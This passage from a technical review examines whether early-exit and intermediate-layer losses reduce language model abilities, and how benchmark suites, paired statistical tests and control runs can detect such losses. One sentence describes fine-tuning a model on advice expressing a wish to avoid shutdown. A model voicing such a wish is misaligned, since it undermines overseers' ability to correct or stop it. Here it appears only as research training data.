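Zhao, Gu and colleagues also tried aligning a middle layer or the last layer with the same target. Both did worse than aligning the third layer, and perplexity rose when the alignment ended, which didn't happen with the third layer. The researchers think that an early target lets the later layers refine what they receive, which matters because the model being trained eventually becomes better than the small one it copies. When they instead trained the large models to reproduce a small model's output probabilities, average accuracy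 fell slightly below that of the controls.

The benefit depended on using the constraint lightly. Of the starting weights tried, 0.1 worked best; 0.3, 1 and 3 all did worse, and 0.01 helped less. Keeping the loss on until step 3,000 gave better results early in training but worse ones at the end. However, these models had two advantages that models being fine-tuned lack. They had no earlier abilities to lose, and their later layers developed alongside the constrained one.

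Constraining intermediate layers can also make early exit harder. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, and many methods match the student's layers to the teacher's one by one. In *LEAP*, Kapadia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether such students could exit early when producing sentence embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to compare texts. A model could exit once its hidden state had almost stopped changing from one layer to the next. Two students trained by layer matching exited early on 0% and 0.7% of sentences. DistilBERT, which Kapadia and colleagues describe as trained only on its teacher's output, did so on up to 71.5%.

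They argue that layer matching spreads the computation evenly across the student's layers, so its hidden state keeps changing until the end. In a 12-layer student they trained, the similarity between the state at layer 6 and the final state was only 0.16. But a student they trained to match only the teacher's final layer didn't exit early either, which doesn't fit this explanation. DistilBERT differs from the other students in more than its loss, so another difference may explain why it could exit early.

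The proposed remedy is another intermediate loss, which trains each layer to resemble the final output. With this loss, the model finished processing 91.9% of sentences by layer 7. The correlation between its similarity ratings and human ones fell from 0.777 to 0.760, but average quality on five search tasks, measured with all layers running, rose slightly. The 0.760 comes from embeddings taken at the early exits, but the score was almost the same when nearly all the layers ran, so stopping early probably didn't cause the drop.

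There may not have been a drop. In a separate experiment, Kapadia and colleagues added the losses one at a time, and the early-exit loss raised the correlation from 0.70 to 0.763. The 0.70 version should have done at least as well as their main baseline, which had much the same training and scored 0.777. Until someone explains that gap, we can't tell from this study whether the early-exit loss makes the full model worse.

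### What the cost depends on

A constraint's depth alone is a poor predictor of how much ability the model loses. In *Late-to-Early Training*, a constraint worked best at the third layer, while the vision networks lost accuracy when the targets were mainly for deeper layers. In Huo and colleagues' translation tests, the strict loss did more damage in the lower layers than in the middle ones, but the targets also differed. When they tested six depths with the same target, the middle of the network gave better results than either end. The right depth may therefore depend on the target.

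Within a method, a stronger constraint can do more harm, but it does not always. Pretraining suffered when the alignment weight was too high, and unlearning removed more general knowledge when the target vector was longer. But Kapadia and colleagues raised the weight of their early-exit loss from 0.1 to 0.8 in short training runs and found no steady change in quality. Comparing weights across these methods means little, because unlearning penalises a squared distance and *Late-to-Early Training* uses a cosine.

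A constraint probably does less damage when it applies to only some of the training text. RMU replaces hidden states with a meaningless vector, but only on text about a few subjects, and it lowered MMLU by only one or two points. LayerSkip's early-exit loss applied to all the training text and lowered MMLU by six points on Llama 3 8B. RMU also had a term protecting ordinary text, changed only three layers and stopped after a few hundred steps, so its smaller drop may not be due to the narrower constraint alone.

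Constraining only some inputs doesn't fully prevent damage on others either. Huo and colleagues applied their extra training losses only to non-English text, but translation from English suffered most. This may be because each Chinese word the model writes becomes part of its input, and so passes through the constrained layers.

The best-supported explanation for whether a constraint reduces ability is how well the target fits the model's task. Huo and colleagues tested strict and loose targets on the same model and data, and one kind roughly halved a translation score while the other raised it. In *Late-to-Early Training*, the target came from a model trained to predict text, which was also the new model's task. Brain recordings are less directly related to labelling photographs, and constraining a model to match them came with a loss of ability. The random vector used in unlearning fits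 no task, and scores on the targeted subjects fell close to chance, though some of the knowledge may survive in the model.

It's easy to decide after training that a target fitted badly, so this explanation needs a measure of fit taken beforehand, such as how closely the gradient of the intermediate loss agrees with the gradient of the last-layer loss on ordinary text. None of these studies reports one. They also measure different kinds of capability loss. In *Late-to-Early Training*, the model has no earlier abilities to retain, unlearning removes some knowledge on purpose, and the study closest to ordinary fine-tuning, by Huo and colleagues, didn't test the model in English.

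## How is a loss of ability detected across a benchmark suite?

To detect a loss of ability, researchers give the original and fine-tuned models the same tests and compare their scores. This can reveal a loss only in abilities that the tests cover, and only if the drop is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Huo and colleagues ran no English benchmarks, for example, so they couldn't have found a loss in English. Many of the drops in the experiments above were just a few points, so the choice of tests and the number of questions in each matter a great deal.

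### Choosing the tests

A multiple-choice question usually takes one token to answer, while a worked solution may take hundreds, over which errors compound. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in two ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only removing the earliest layers did much damage. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle or later layers also lowered accuracy substantially. A suite that scores only the probabilities of given options could therefore miss a large loss in a model's ability to produce answers.

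Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, compared answer formats more closely. They damaged eight instruction-tuned models in seven ways, such as adding noise to the weights, removing layers and applying standard compression methods. They set 16 tasks in four formats: choosing among options, writing the bare answer, writing it in JSON (a structured data format) and writing it twice in a template. To compare how fast the scores fell, they fitted the curve

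share of ability left = exp(−n × damage)

where a larger n means a more fragile combination of task and format. Under random damage, n was typically 1.5 times as large for a bare answer as for a choice, 2.5 times as large for JSON and 8 times as large for the double answer. If damage left 80% of a model's ability to choose the right option, the model would keep about 72% of its ability to write the answer, 57% in JSON and 17% in the double format.

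Wang and Bagci found that, in the double format at intermediate damage, 83% of the errors broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. Scoring content and format separately therefore shows whether a model has lost knowledge or only stopped following the template. Facts with rare answers disappeared first, so a recall test needs to include some obscure facts. However, they damaged finished models and did no training, and the order of failure didn't hold reliably for long answers. Their results help identify which tests are sensitive, but can't be used to predict what early supervision will damage.

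*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that tests with short generated answers ranked models differently from single-token multiple-choice tests. The lists of accepted answers were also often incomplete, so the scorer marked some correct answers wrong. The model's developers rewrote five of these tests as multiple choice, which makes scoring more reliable. A suite for detecting capability loss should still keep some generated answers, because the ability to write an answer is more easily lost than the ability to choose one.

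Both runs also need the same prompts, software and scoring rules. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, rescored the same outputs with a different rule for finding the final answer, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured a 39-point drop in a compressed Llama 3.3 70B. The drop was much smaller when they ran the model with different software, so they suspect a bug in the first program. A very large drop is a good reason to read some of the outputs before attributing it to the training.

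A suite for fine-tuned models should cover at least general knowledge, recall with free-form answers, multi-step mathematics, writing working code and instruction following. *CapTrack* tested models after further training on legal and medical material and found that general-knowledge tests did not capture all the losses. The largest were in robustness and in default behaviour, such as how readily a model helps. Half of LayerSkip's eighteen tests cover common sense, and none covers instruction following.

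The mix of tests affects the average. Across LayerSkip's fifteen tests, which cover common sense, reading, knowledge and recall and include GSM8K, Llama 3 8B's average score fell by 2.0 points, although its GSM8K score fell by 9.2. Gains on some tests can also offset losses on others. In *CompressionBench* (2026), which had AI agents compress language models, one agent's successive compressed versions fell from 88% to 72% on GSM8K while improving on HumanEval and TriviaQA.

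Perplexity improved over the same versions, as it did for Llama 3 8B in LayerSkip. A perplexity test has the model predict each token of a fixed text from the correct tokens before it, so it doesn't show what happens when the model writes an answer and its own mistakes become part of what it reads next. Perplexity also gives one number for all of a model's abilities. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found that perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked compressed models correctly by how much they had lost on financial classification, but not on numerical questions. Perplexity is still worth measuring because a large rise is a clear warning.

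Scores near chance need separate treatment. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* estimates how many answers a model really knows by assuming that it guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know:

share known = (k × score − 1) / (k − 1)

Llama 3.2 1B scored 31.2% on MMLU before LayerSkip training, so by this formula it answered only 8.3% of the questions without guessing. Afterwards it scored slightly below chance, so the estimate fell to zero. The estimate for Llama 3 8B fell from 55.3% to 47.3%. Both models lost about 8 percentage points, but for the smaller model that was all the ability MMLU had detected. If someone trained the smaller model further and its score stayed at 25%, the steady score would be no evidence that it had retained its abilities, because it was already scoring at about chance.

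### How much of a drop could be chance?

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much. If two models answer separate sets of n questions and score p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

If the models did not truly differ, the measured difference would be more than two standard errors from zero only about one time in twenty. The table shows the formula applied to four of Elhoushi and colleagues' results, in percentage points.

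| Model | Test | Questions | Change | Standard error | Size of change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 1,319 | −9.2 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 14,042 | −2.9 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 1,319 | −2.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | HumanEval | 164 | +2.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

The drops in the first two rows are far too large to be explained by which questions the tests happened to contain. The MMLU drop is less than a third the size of Llama 3 8B's GSM8K drop, but it is just as well established because MMLU has more than ten times as many questions. The HumanEval gain is well within the noise, since a change on that test would have to reach nearly eight points, or about 13 problems, to be two standard errors from zero.

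Llama 2 7B's drop on GSM8K is less certain, because a change this large in either direction would happen by chance about one time in nine. Yet the drop is nearly as large as Llama 3 8B's as a share of the original score. Llama 2 7B solved so few problems to begin with that even a serious loss is hard to detect, so a suite for weak models needs easier problems or many more problems.

These standard errors account only for the choice of questions. Training the same model again with the data in a different order would give somewhat different scores, and the size of that variation can't be measured from a single run. The drop of 4.7 standard errors is therefore strong evidence that this Llama 3 8B model got worse at school maths, but weaker evidence that the recipe would always have that effect.

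### Comparing the answers question by question

Both models answer the same questions, but the formula treats the two runs as if each had its own. On most questions the models are both right or both wrong. Those questions contribute nothing to the difference in scores, so the formula usually overstates the uncertainty. Kübler and colleagues give a typical case in which each model scores about 50%, and 10% of the answers change between right and wrong. The formula then makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large, so real losses can be mistaken for noise.

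A paired comparison uses the answers to individual problems. The LayerSkip tables give only total scores, so the split below is invented, but its totals match Llama 2 7B's GSM8K scores of 189 problems solved before training and 161 after.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 124 | 65 |
| Wrong before | 37 | 1,093 |

McNemar's test uses only the 102 answers that changed, of which 65 are losses and 37 are gains. If the training had made no difference overall, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 65 or more losses would occur only about four times in a thousand, so the drop would be convincing.

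The same 28-problem drop could also come from many more changes. If the answers before and after were unrelated, the model would lose about 166 problems and gain 138. A fair coin would give at least 166 heads in 304 tosses about 6% of the time. The unpaired formula gives a similar probability, because a one-in-nine chance of a change in either direction is about a one-in-eighteen chance of a drop. Without the individual answers, we can't tell whether Llama 2 7B's drop on GSM8K was well established.

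The exact version of the test calculates this probability directly and works for small numbers. For larger ones there is an approximation:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(number of changed answers) / n

This comes to 0.8 points with 102 changed answers and 1.3 points with 304.

Some benchmark answers can change between runs of the same model. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command, always taking the most probable token, and 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the software or hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which can vary, and they occasionally change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. Answers switch in both directions, so the total score rarely changes much. Running the original model twice shows how many switches to expect without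 any training.

The test can detect very small losses if there are enough questions. Kübler and colleagues compressed part of the same model's working memory and tested it on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and chance would produce a drop that large about twice in 100,000 tries. This compression changed 9.0% of the answers. Another compressed version changed 8.7% with no loss of accuracy, so the number of changed answers alone can't show whether a model has become worse.

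### Counting losses and gains separately

The change in the total score can also understate how many problems the model can no longer solve. In the invented example, the score fell by 15%, but the model lost 65 of the 189 problems it could solve before, or 34%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of previously correct answers lost, and leaves out tests on which the original model got too few questions right for that share to be meaningful.

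Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one task. The median change in the total score was 2.2 points, while the median share of answers that changed was 12.0%. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, the compressed model lost correct answers on 17.17% of the questions in one MMLU subject and gained them on another 17.17%.

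Fine-tuning can produce the same cancellation, which is why *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* counts losses and gains separately. On multiple-choice tests it also subtracts the losses that guessing alone would produce:

expected false losses = (1 − score before)/(k − 1) × (1 − score after)

The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the chance of getting such a question wrong afterwards. For Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, their product is 17% of all questions, twice the 8.3% that the model could answer without guessing. The formula for false gains gives the same number, so guessing inflates both counts equally and does not change the difference between them. But the correction assumes that the two models guess independently. Two versions of one model will often make the same guess, in which case the formula subtracts too much.

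Further losses can occur and reverse during training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks each question across saved checkpoints and separately adds up the rises and falls in the model's success rate. If a model solves a problem at first, fails it halfway through training and solves it again at the end, this method records one full loss and one full recovery, while a before-and-after comparison shows no change. With early-layer supervision, such a record could show whether an ability disappears when the supervision starts and returns as the later layers adapt.

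### Testing many abilities at once

The more benchmarks a suite contains, the more likely it is that at least one shows a drop by chance. With eighteen independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0028. Holm's method is less strict but still limits the chance of any false alarm to the same 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next smallest with 0.05/17 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

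Llama 2 13B's 1.5-point drop on MMLU is 2.5 standard errors by the unpaired formula, which gives a p-value of about 0.012. The drop would be statistically significant as a single result, but not after correction for eighteen results. The drops of 4.7 and 4.9 standard errors would easily remain significant after the correction.

Correction makes it easier to overlook a real loss, so it helps to combine the evidence as well. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways:

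- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and runs one McNemar test on the totals. It works best when a small loss affects everything. Large benchmarks dominate it, so a collapse on HumanEval's 164 problems could vanish among MMLU's 14,042.
- The maximum-drop test takes the benchmark with the most striking drop and simulates how striking the worst result would be by chance. To do this, it keeps the number of changed answers on each benchmark and decides by coin toss whether each is a loss or a gain. It works best when only one ability suffers.
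- Fisher's method calculates −2 × Σ ln(p) from the separate p-values and checks whether the sum is larger than chance would give. It falls between the other two.

LayerSkip's losses were concentrated in a few kinds of benchmark, so the maximum-drop test would probably suit early supervision best. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of the three p-values is below the threshold. With a 5% threshold, the false-alarm rate could in principle reach 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations.

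Averaging each ability over repeated training runs can hide large losses. Suppose one run loses ten points in maths and a second loses ten in recall. The averages show a worst loss of five points, although each model lost ten points in one ability. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* therefore also takes the largest loss in each run and averages those losses.

### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

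A study with too few questions will seldom find a significant drop, however much damage the training did. To show that a model has kept an ability, researchers need to rule out a loss large enough to matter. They first choose a non-inferiority margin, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) advises basing it on the smallest difference of practical interest and fixing it before seeing the data. They then calculate how bad the true change could plausibly be:

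worst plausible change = measured change − 1.645 × standard error

The value 1.645 gives one-sided 95% confidence. If the worst plausible change is smaller than the margin, the new model is non-inferior. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses a two-sided 95% interval, which is slightly stricter, and recommends basing the margin on a practical need rather than a round number.

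Two of Elhoushi and colleagues' results show how much testing against a margin can differ from looking for a significant drop. With a three-point margin and the unpaired formula, Llama 2 13B would pass on MMLU even though its 1.5-point drop is statistically significant, because the true drop could plausibly be as large as 2.5 points but not three. Llama 2 7B would fail on HumanEval. Its score rose by 2.5 points, but the benchmark is so small that a true loss of 3.9 points remains plausible.

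*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, all under five points and so within its ten-point margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applied a three-point margin to 542 programming tasks and used Holm's method to correct for testing several model sizes. The compressed model with 3 billion parameters passed easily, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions narrowly failed, with p-values of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05.

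A margin in points isn't equally strict for every model. Three points is less than 5% of Llama 3 8B's MMLU score, but about a fifth of Llama 2 7B's GSM8K score and nearly half of the points Llama 3.2 1B scored above chance on MMLU. For weak models, the margin makes more sense as a share of the points scored above chance before fine-tuning.

Smaller margins need many more questions. Singh's formula is

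questions needed = 6.18 × share of answers that change / margin²

For a typical compressed model on MMLU, where 14% of the answers change, a three-point margin requires 962 questions, a two-point margin 2,164 and a one-point margin 8,656. At GSM8K's typical rate of change, a two-point margin requires 1,184 questions, so its 1,319 problems are just enough. But in the quarter of comparisons with the most changes, the same margin would require at least 3,068. If 10% of the answers on HumanEval changed, its 164 problems would be enough only for a margin of about six points. Fine-tuning with early supervision may well change more answers than compression does, in which case it would require larger tests.

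Singh says these numbers of questions give an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is no true difference. But showing equivalence requires ruling out both a large rise and a large fall, and the formula's numbers give only about a 60% chance of doing that. The 80% figure is correct for non-inferiority, which requires ruling out only a large fall. If there were a true loss smaller than the margin, more questions would be needed.

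A claim that every ability survived requires the model to pass every benchmark, so no correction for multiple tests is necessary. But an undamaged model can easily fail this requirement. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent benchmarks, it will pass all eight only 17% of the time.

Few published claims meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none was based on a margin set in advance. Elhoushi and colleagues call LayerSkip's losses on Llama 2 minimal, but they don't define how large a drop would still count as minimal.

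### A worked example: Shapiro's retention tests

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, planned such a test before training with intermediate supervision. Shapiro started with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a 24-layer model with about half a billion parameters. The first six and last six layers were left unchanged, and the middle twelve were trained to run several times in a row, with a small added connection that feeds in the output of the first six layers on each repeat. When the middle layers run only once, the converted model executes the same 24 layers in the same order as the original, so the same tests can be used on both.

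The training task was to follow a chain of rules. For example, given that Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, the model had to name who comes three steps after Ben. Shapiro read the model's state after every pass through the middle layers and trained the model so that this state gave Max after the first pass, Eve after the second and Kai after the third. In the last stage of training, only the final answer counted, but the model kept solving the problems step by step.

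To test retention, Shapiro preregistered a comparison on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, fixing the tests and the margin before the results came in. The study compared four trained checkpoints with the original model on 5,197 questions from the easy set and 2,590 from the harder one, and allowed a drop of three points. It used paired tests with a Bonferroni correction for the eight comparisons.

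All eight comparisons passed. The only sign of a loss was on the easy set, where the checkpoint trained on the longest chains answered 3,962 questions correctly, against 3,976 for the original. The p-value was 0.0385 before correction and 0.308 after it. A net loss of 14 with the uncorrected p-value implies that the model lost 27 correct answers and gained 13, so fewer than 1% of its answers switched between right and wrong. The drop is 0.27 points, and the true loss is unlikely to exceed half a point, so the result would be well within the three-point margin even if it had stayed significant after correction.

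Pairing reduced the standard error from 0.83 points to 0.12. Under the unpaired formula, the drop would be only a third of a standard error.

The result applies only when the model runs its middle layers once. Shapiro tested an earlier checkpoint with more passes through those layers, using a sample of the harder ARC questions. It answered 155 correctly with one pass, the same number as the original model, and 71 with eight. A benchmark suite should therefore test the model with the number of passes people will use.

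Further training did break the limits. Shapiro tried to teach the model to follow the rules backwards while rehearsing the forward task. The model solved all 64 test problems on the new task and stayed above the required 93% on the old one. But its accuracy on the study's own verbal version of the forward task, with sentences about people handing a token to each other, fell by 5.86 points, more than the preregistered limit of three. If this check had 256 questions, as it did elsewhere in the study, the model lost 15 correct answers. A third attempt, with another version of the backward task, lowered the verbal score from a reference of 227 out of 256 to 171.

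Shapiro also tried a version that froze all the original weights and trained only about 6 million added ones. Overall, it learned the forward task as well as the larger version. When Shapiro then trained it on the backward task, it broke the limits within 100 steps. It solved only 2 of 64 backward problems, its accuracy on the forward task fell to 9% at the worst chain length, and its verbal score dropped from 60 to 49 out of 256. Its arithmetic score barely changed, from 60 to 59 out of 64, so a suite that tested only arithmetic would have missed the collapse.

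Shapiro didn't run the ARC comparison on this smaller version because its original weights never changed. Anyone can therefore recover the original model by removing the added weights, but the model could still lose abilities while those weights are in use.

The arithmetic check was also too small for its three-point limit, which is less than two of its 64 questions. In one comparison, the control model went from 60 right answers to 58, and under the rules Shapiro had to stop that run halfway through the planned training. A paired test on two changed answers gives a p-value of 0.5, so the drop was no evidence of damage. A fixed limit on a small test will stop many healthy runs, and it would have been better to run a larger test before ending the training.

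The study is limited evidence about intermediate supervision. It covers one small model, has one author, and relies mostly on ARC to measure retention, with no tests of recall, code or open-ended writing. Shapiro argues that the ARC results are meaningful because the same set of tests detected real damage in the later experiments. But the reported failures were on the study's own tasks, so they don't show that ARC would have detected the damage.

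LayerSkip suggests that Shapiro's two ARC comparisons might have missed a loss of ability. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, its MMLU score fell to chance, but its ARC scores fell by only 0.3 points on the easy set and 0.7 on the harder one. With as many questions as Shapiro used, the model would very probably have passed both comparisons.

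## How can the damage be traced to the early supervision?

A model's benchmark score may fall after early supervision for reasons other than the intermediate loss. The new data may be poorer than the original data, the learning rate may be too high, or layer dropout may itself do harm. The model may also have picked up a style of answering that the scorer marks as wrong.

New data alone can raise or lower test scores by several points. Bae and colleagues continued training three released models on the same public text collection, with no early-exit loss. After 60 billion tokens, Gemma 2B's average on seven tests fell from 61.7% to 58.6%, Pythia 1B's barely changed, and TinyLlama 1.1B's rose from 43.3% to 47.4%. TinyLlama had already been pretrained on this collection, while Gemma's original data was probably better. If these runs had included an early-exit loss, comparing the results with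 the released models would have made the loss look harmful in Gemma and helpful in TinyLlama.

### Four runs

Separating the main causes requires at least four models. The three that are fine-tuned use the same data in the same order, with the same number of steps and learning rate.

| Model | New data | Intermediate loss | Layer dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | no | no | no |
| Matched control | yes | no | no |
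| Intermediate loss alone | yes | yes | no |
| Full recipe | yes | yes | yes |

Further training alone causes the drop from the original model to the matched control. Adding the intermediate loss causes the drop from the control to the third model, and adding layer dropout causes any further drop in the full recipe.

LayerSkip's GSM8K scores for Llama 3 8B show why the two middle rows matter. The table below uses invented scores for those rows in three cases, all of which fit the published figures.

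| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (measured) | 54.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Matched control | 52.0 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Intermediate loss alone | 47.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Full recipe (measured) | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Cost of the intermediate loss | 5.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

In case C, the new data would have improved the model's arithmetic, and the early loss would have reduced it by more than the published drop.

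A fifth run with layer dropout alone would show whether it interacts with the early supervision. If each lowers the score by one point alone but the two together lower it by four, the other two points come from their interaction. Kapadia and colleagues added their early-exit loss after three other losses, so the gain they found is its effect when those losses are present, which may differ from its effect alone.

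The last layer's loss should also have the same weight in every run. LayerSkip doesn't keep this weight constant, so some of any drop in capability could come from training the last layer less rather than from what the early layers learned.

Each run needs several random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by more than the effect in question. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained one model with three seeds and got 68.7% ± 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. If 2.5 is the standard deviation, the standard error of the difference between two such averages is

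2.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 2.0 points

With three seeds in each group, the difference would have to be almost six points to be significant at the 5% level, while a little over two points would be enough with ten seeds in each.

Another way to test whether the intermediate loss causes the drop is to vary the loss's weight. If it is the cause, the drop should grow with the weight, but there is no reason to expect this from ordinary forgetting. Bae and colleagues ran a small sweep of weights on looped Gemma models that use each layer twice, with small added matrices to make the two passes differ. They trained each model on 15 billion more tokens with an early-exit loss.

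| Parameters, without embeddings | Change in average accuracy, weight 0.1 | Change, weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 billion | −1.8 | −2.7 |
| 1.15 billion | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| 1.30 billion | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| 1.60 billion | −2.2 | −3.2 |

Full-size Gemma lost 1.3 points over another 15 billion tokens without any early-exit loss, and Bae and colleagues advise reading the other drops against that figure. Subtracting it leaves a drop of 0.5 to 0.9 points attributable to the early loss at a weight of 0.1, and 1.1 to 1.9 points at 0.3. The subtraction is rough because full-size Gemma has no loops. Comparing the two weights gives better evidence, since only the weight differs and all four models lost more at the higher one. A looped Gemma without the added matrices lost 0.9 points at a weight of 0.1, but this drop alone doesn't show damage from the early loss, because the full-size model lost more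 without it.

### What LayerSkip's comparisons isolate

For their main results, Elhoushi and colleagues have only the top and bottom rows of the four-run design, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drops on MMLU and GSM8K the early-exit loss caused. The comparison between the two Llama 2 models is also complicated, because the 7B model's learning rate was 1.5 times the 13B model's.

The code fine-tuning of Llama 1 7B is much closer to the full design. Elhoushi and colleagues trained versions with layer dropout alone, the early-exit loss alone, both and neither, at the same learning rate. Since the version with both did almost as well as the control, neither technique harmed coding much, unless their effects cancelled out. They plot the single-technique versions but don't discuss those versions' last-layer results separately.

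The one figure reported for this comparison is the overlap between the generated code and the reference solutions on HumanEval, which was 0.0513 for both the control and the LayerSkip model. Two separately trained models would rarely agree to four decimal places, so the same model may have produced both scores. Overlap is also a poor test of whether a program works.

The from-scratch experiments compare the same four versions, and their last-layer results were mixed. On news summaries, the overlap with human-written summaries was 0.063 both with and without LayerSkip for the 1.5B model, but rose from 0.060 to 0.067 with LayerSkip for the 7B model. The cleanest test of the early-exit loss is the version that uses it without dropout, which apparently trained at the control's learning rate. Elhoushi and colleagues describe the last-layer results for all the versions together, so their account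 doesn't show what the loss did alone.

In the remaining case, TOPv2, the full model scored three points below a control with the same learning rate. This is the paper's best evidence that the recipe can do harm, but it doesn't show that the early-exit loss was the cause, because the run also used layer dropout of up to 20%, twice the rate in the main experiments.

Layer dropout could plausibly account for part of the drop. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models with and without it. At a rate of 0.1, layer dropout raised the loss on held-out text by 3.2% in a model with 271 million parameters (about 8% in perplexity) and by 2.8% in one with 503 million (about 6%). With better settings, the damage shrank or disappeared.

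One of those settings is whether to scale up a layer's correction to the hidden state during training to compensate for dropout. If a layer drops out 10% of the time, it adds on average only 90% of its usual correction during training. In ordinary use it adds the full correction, so later layers receive slightly different input from what they trained on. Dividing the correction by 0.9 during training removes the mismatch on average. Neither LayerSkip's formula nor its implementation in the training library torchtune includes this factor. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues found that without it, settings such as the learning rate need retuning for each dropout rate.

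A later paper with the same lead author as LayerSkip cites the original LayerSkip results as a case of layer dropout reducing accuracy. LayerSkip (2024) had tentatively attributed the loss to the difficulty of making Llama 3's early layers predict text. The published runs are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

*Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) reports a more direct comparison for another early-exit method. The model's final layer performed almost the same whether training used the whole loss or only the cross-entropy term, which scores the predictions. This is good evidence that the other terms did little harm. It would show that early supervision as a whole did little harm only if the cross-entropy term applied to the last layer alone, because otherwise the control also had early supervision.

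### Large losses without early supervision

Ordinary fine-tuning can cause far larger losses than any in the LayerSkip tables. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight were trained on mathematics, eight on coding, and three on estimating nutrients from meal descriptions. Scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points. The table gives some of the averages.

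| Fine-tuned for | Test of a general ability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | Maths problems in several languages | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Coding | Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Coding | Planning (ACPBench) | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Nutrition | Recognising that a message isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

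The 33.2 is an average over eleven such rows. Without the two nutrition rows, it is 23.7. Many of the losses also concern the form of the answer. One nutrition model gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!", and one maths model solved a problem correctly but failed because its answer contained a capital R when the instructions asked for lowercase. These models had probably overfitted to the format of their training data, which is a fault but not a loss of knowledge.

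If one of these runs had included an early-exit loss, someone comparing the result with the original model could have blamed that loss for a drop of twenty or thirty points that would have happened anyway. They could also have missed a few points of real damage from the early-exit loss, which would be hard to see within a drop that large.

Tang and colleagues' remedy is to give the original model the fine-tuned model's answer and have it write the final one. This brought general scores to within 2.2 points of the original's on average. Because the original model wrote the final answers, these scores don't show that the fine-tuned weights kept their general abilities. When the nutrition models were given their own answers instead, they still recognised only 17.9% of the messages that weren't about food.

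The damage can depend on which model wrote the training text as well as on what the text says. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on advice that expressed either concern for animals or a wish to avoid shutdown. They started from the same responses each time and changed only which model rewrote them. The original model scored about 73% on GPQA. After training on its own rewrites it scored 67% to 69%, and after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 it scored 57% to 60%. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little damage as the model's own, so the greater capability of the other writers doesn't explain the loss. MMLU scores did not clearly differ between the versions. They cite earlier work that attributes such damage to an unfamiliar style of reasoning, which would do the most harm on questions that need a lot of reasoning.

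LayerSkip's capability losses have a similar pattern, with larger relative drops in step-by-step arithmetic than in multiple-choice common-sense questions. A developer who fine-tunes on another model's solutions and adds an early loss could see this pattern even if the early loss had no effect. The developer could rule this out only by comparing the model with a control trained on the same solutions without the early loss.

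### Suppressed or erased?

A model may fail a test because training erased the ability or made it harder to use. In a recovery test, researchers try to tell which happened by briefly training the damaged model on something that can't teach the ability, then testing it again.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

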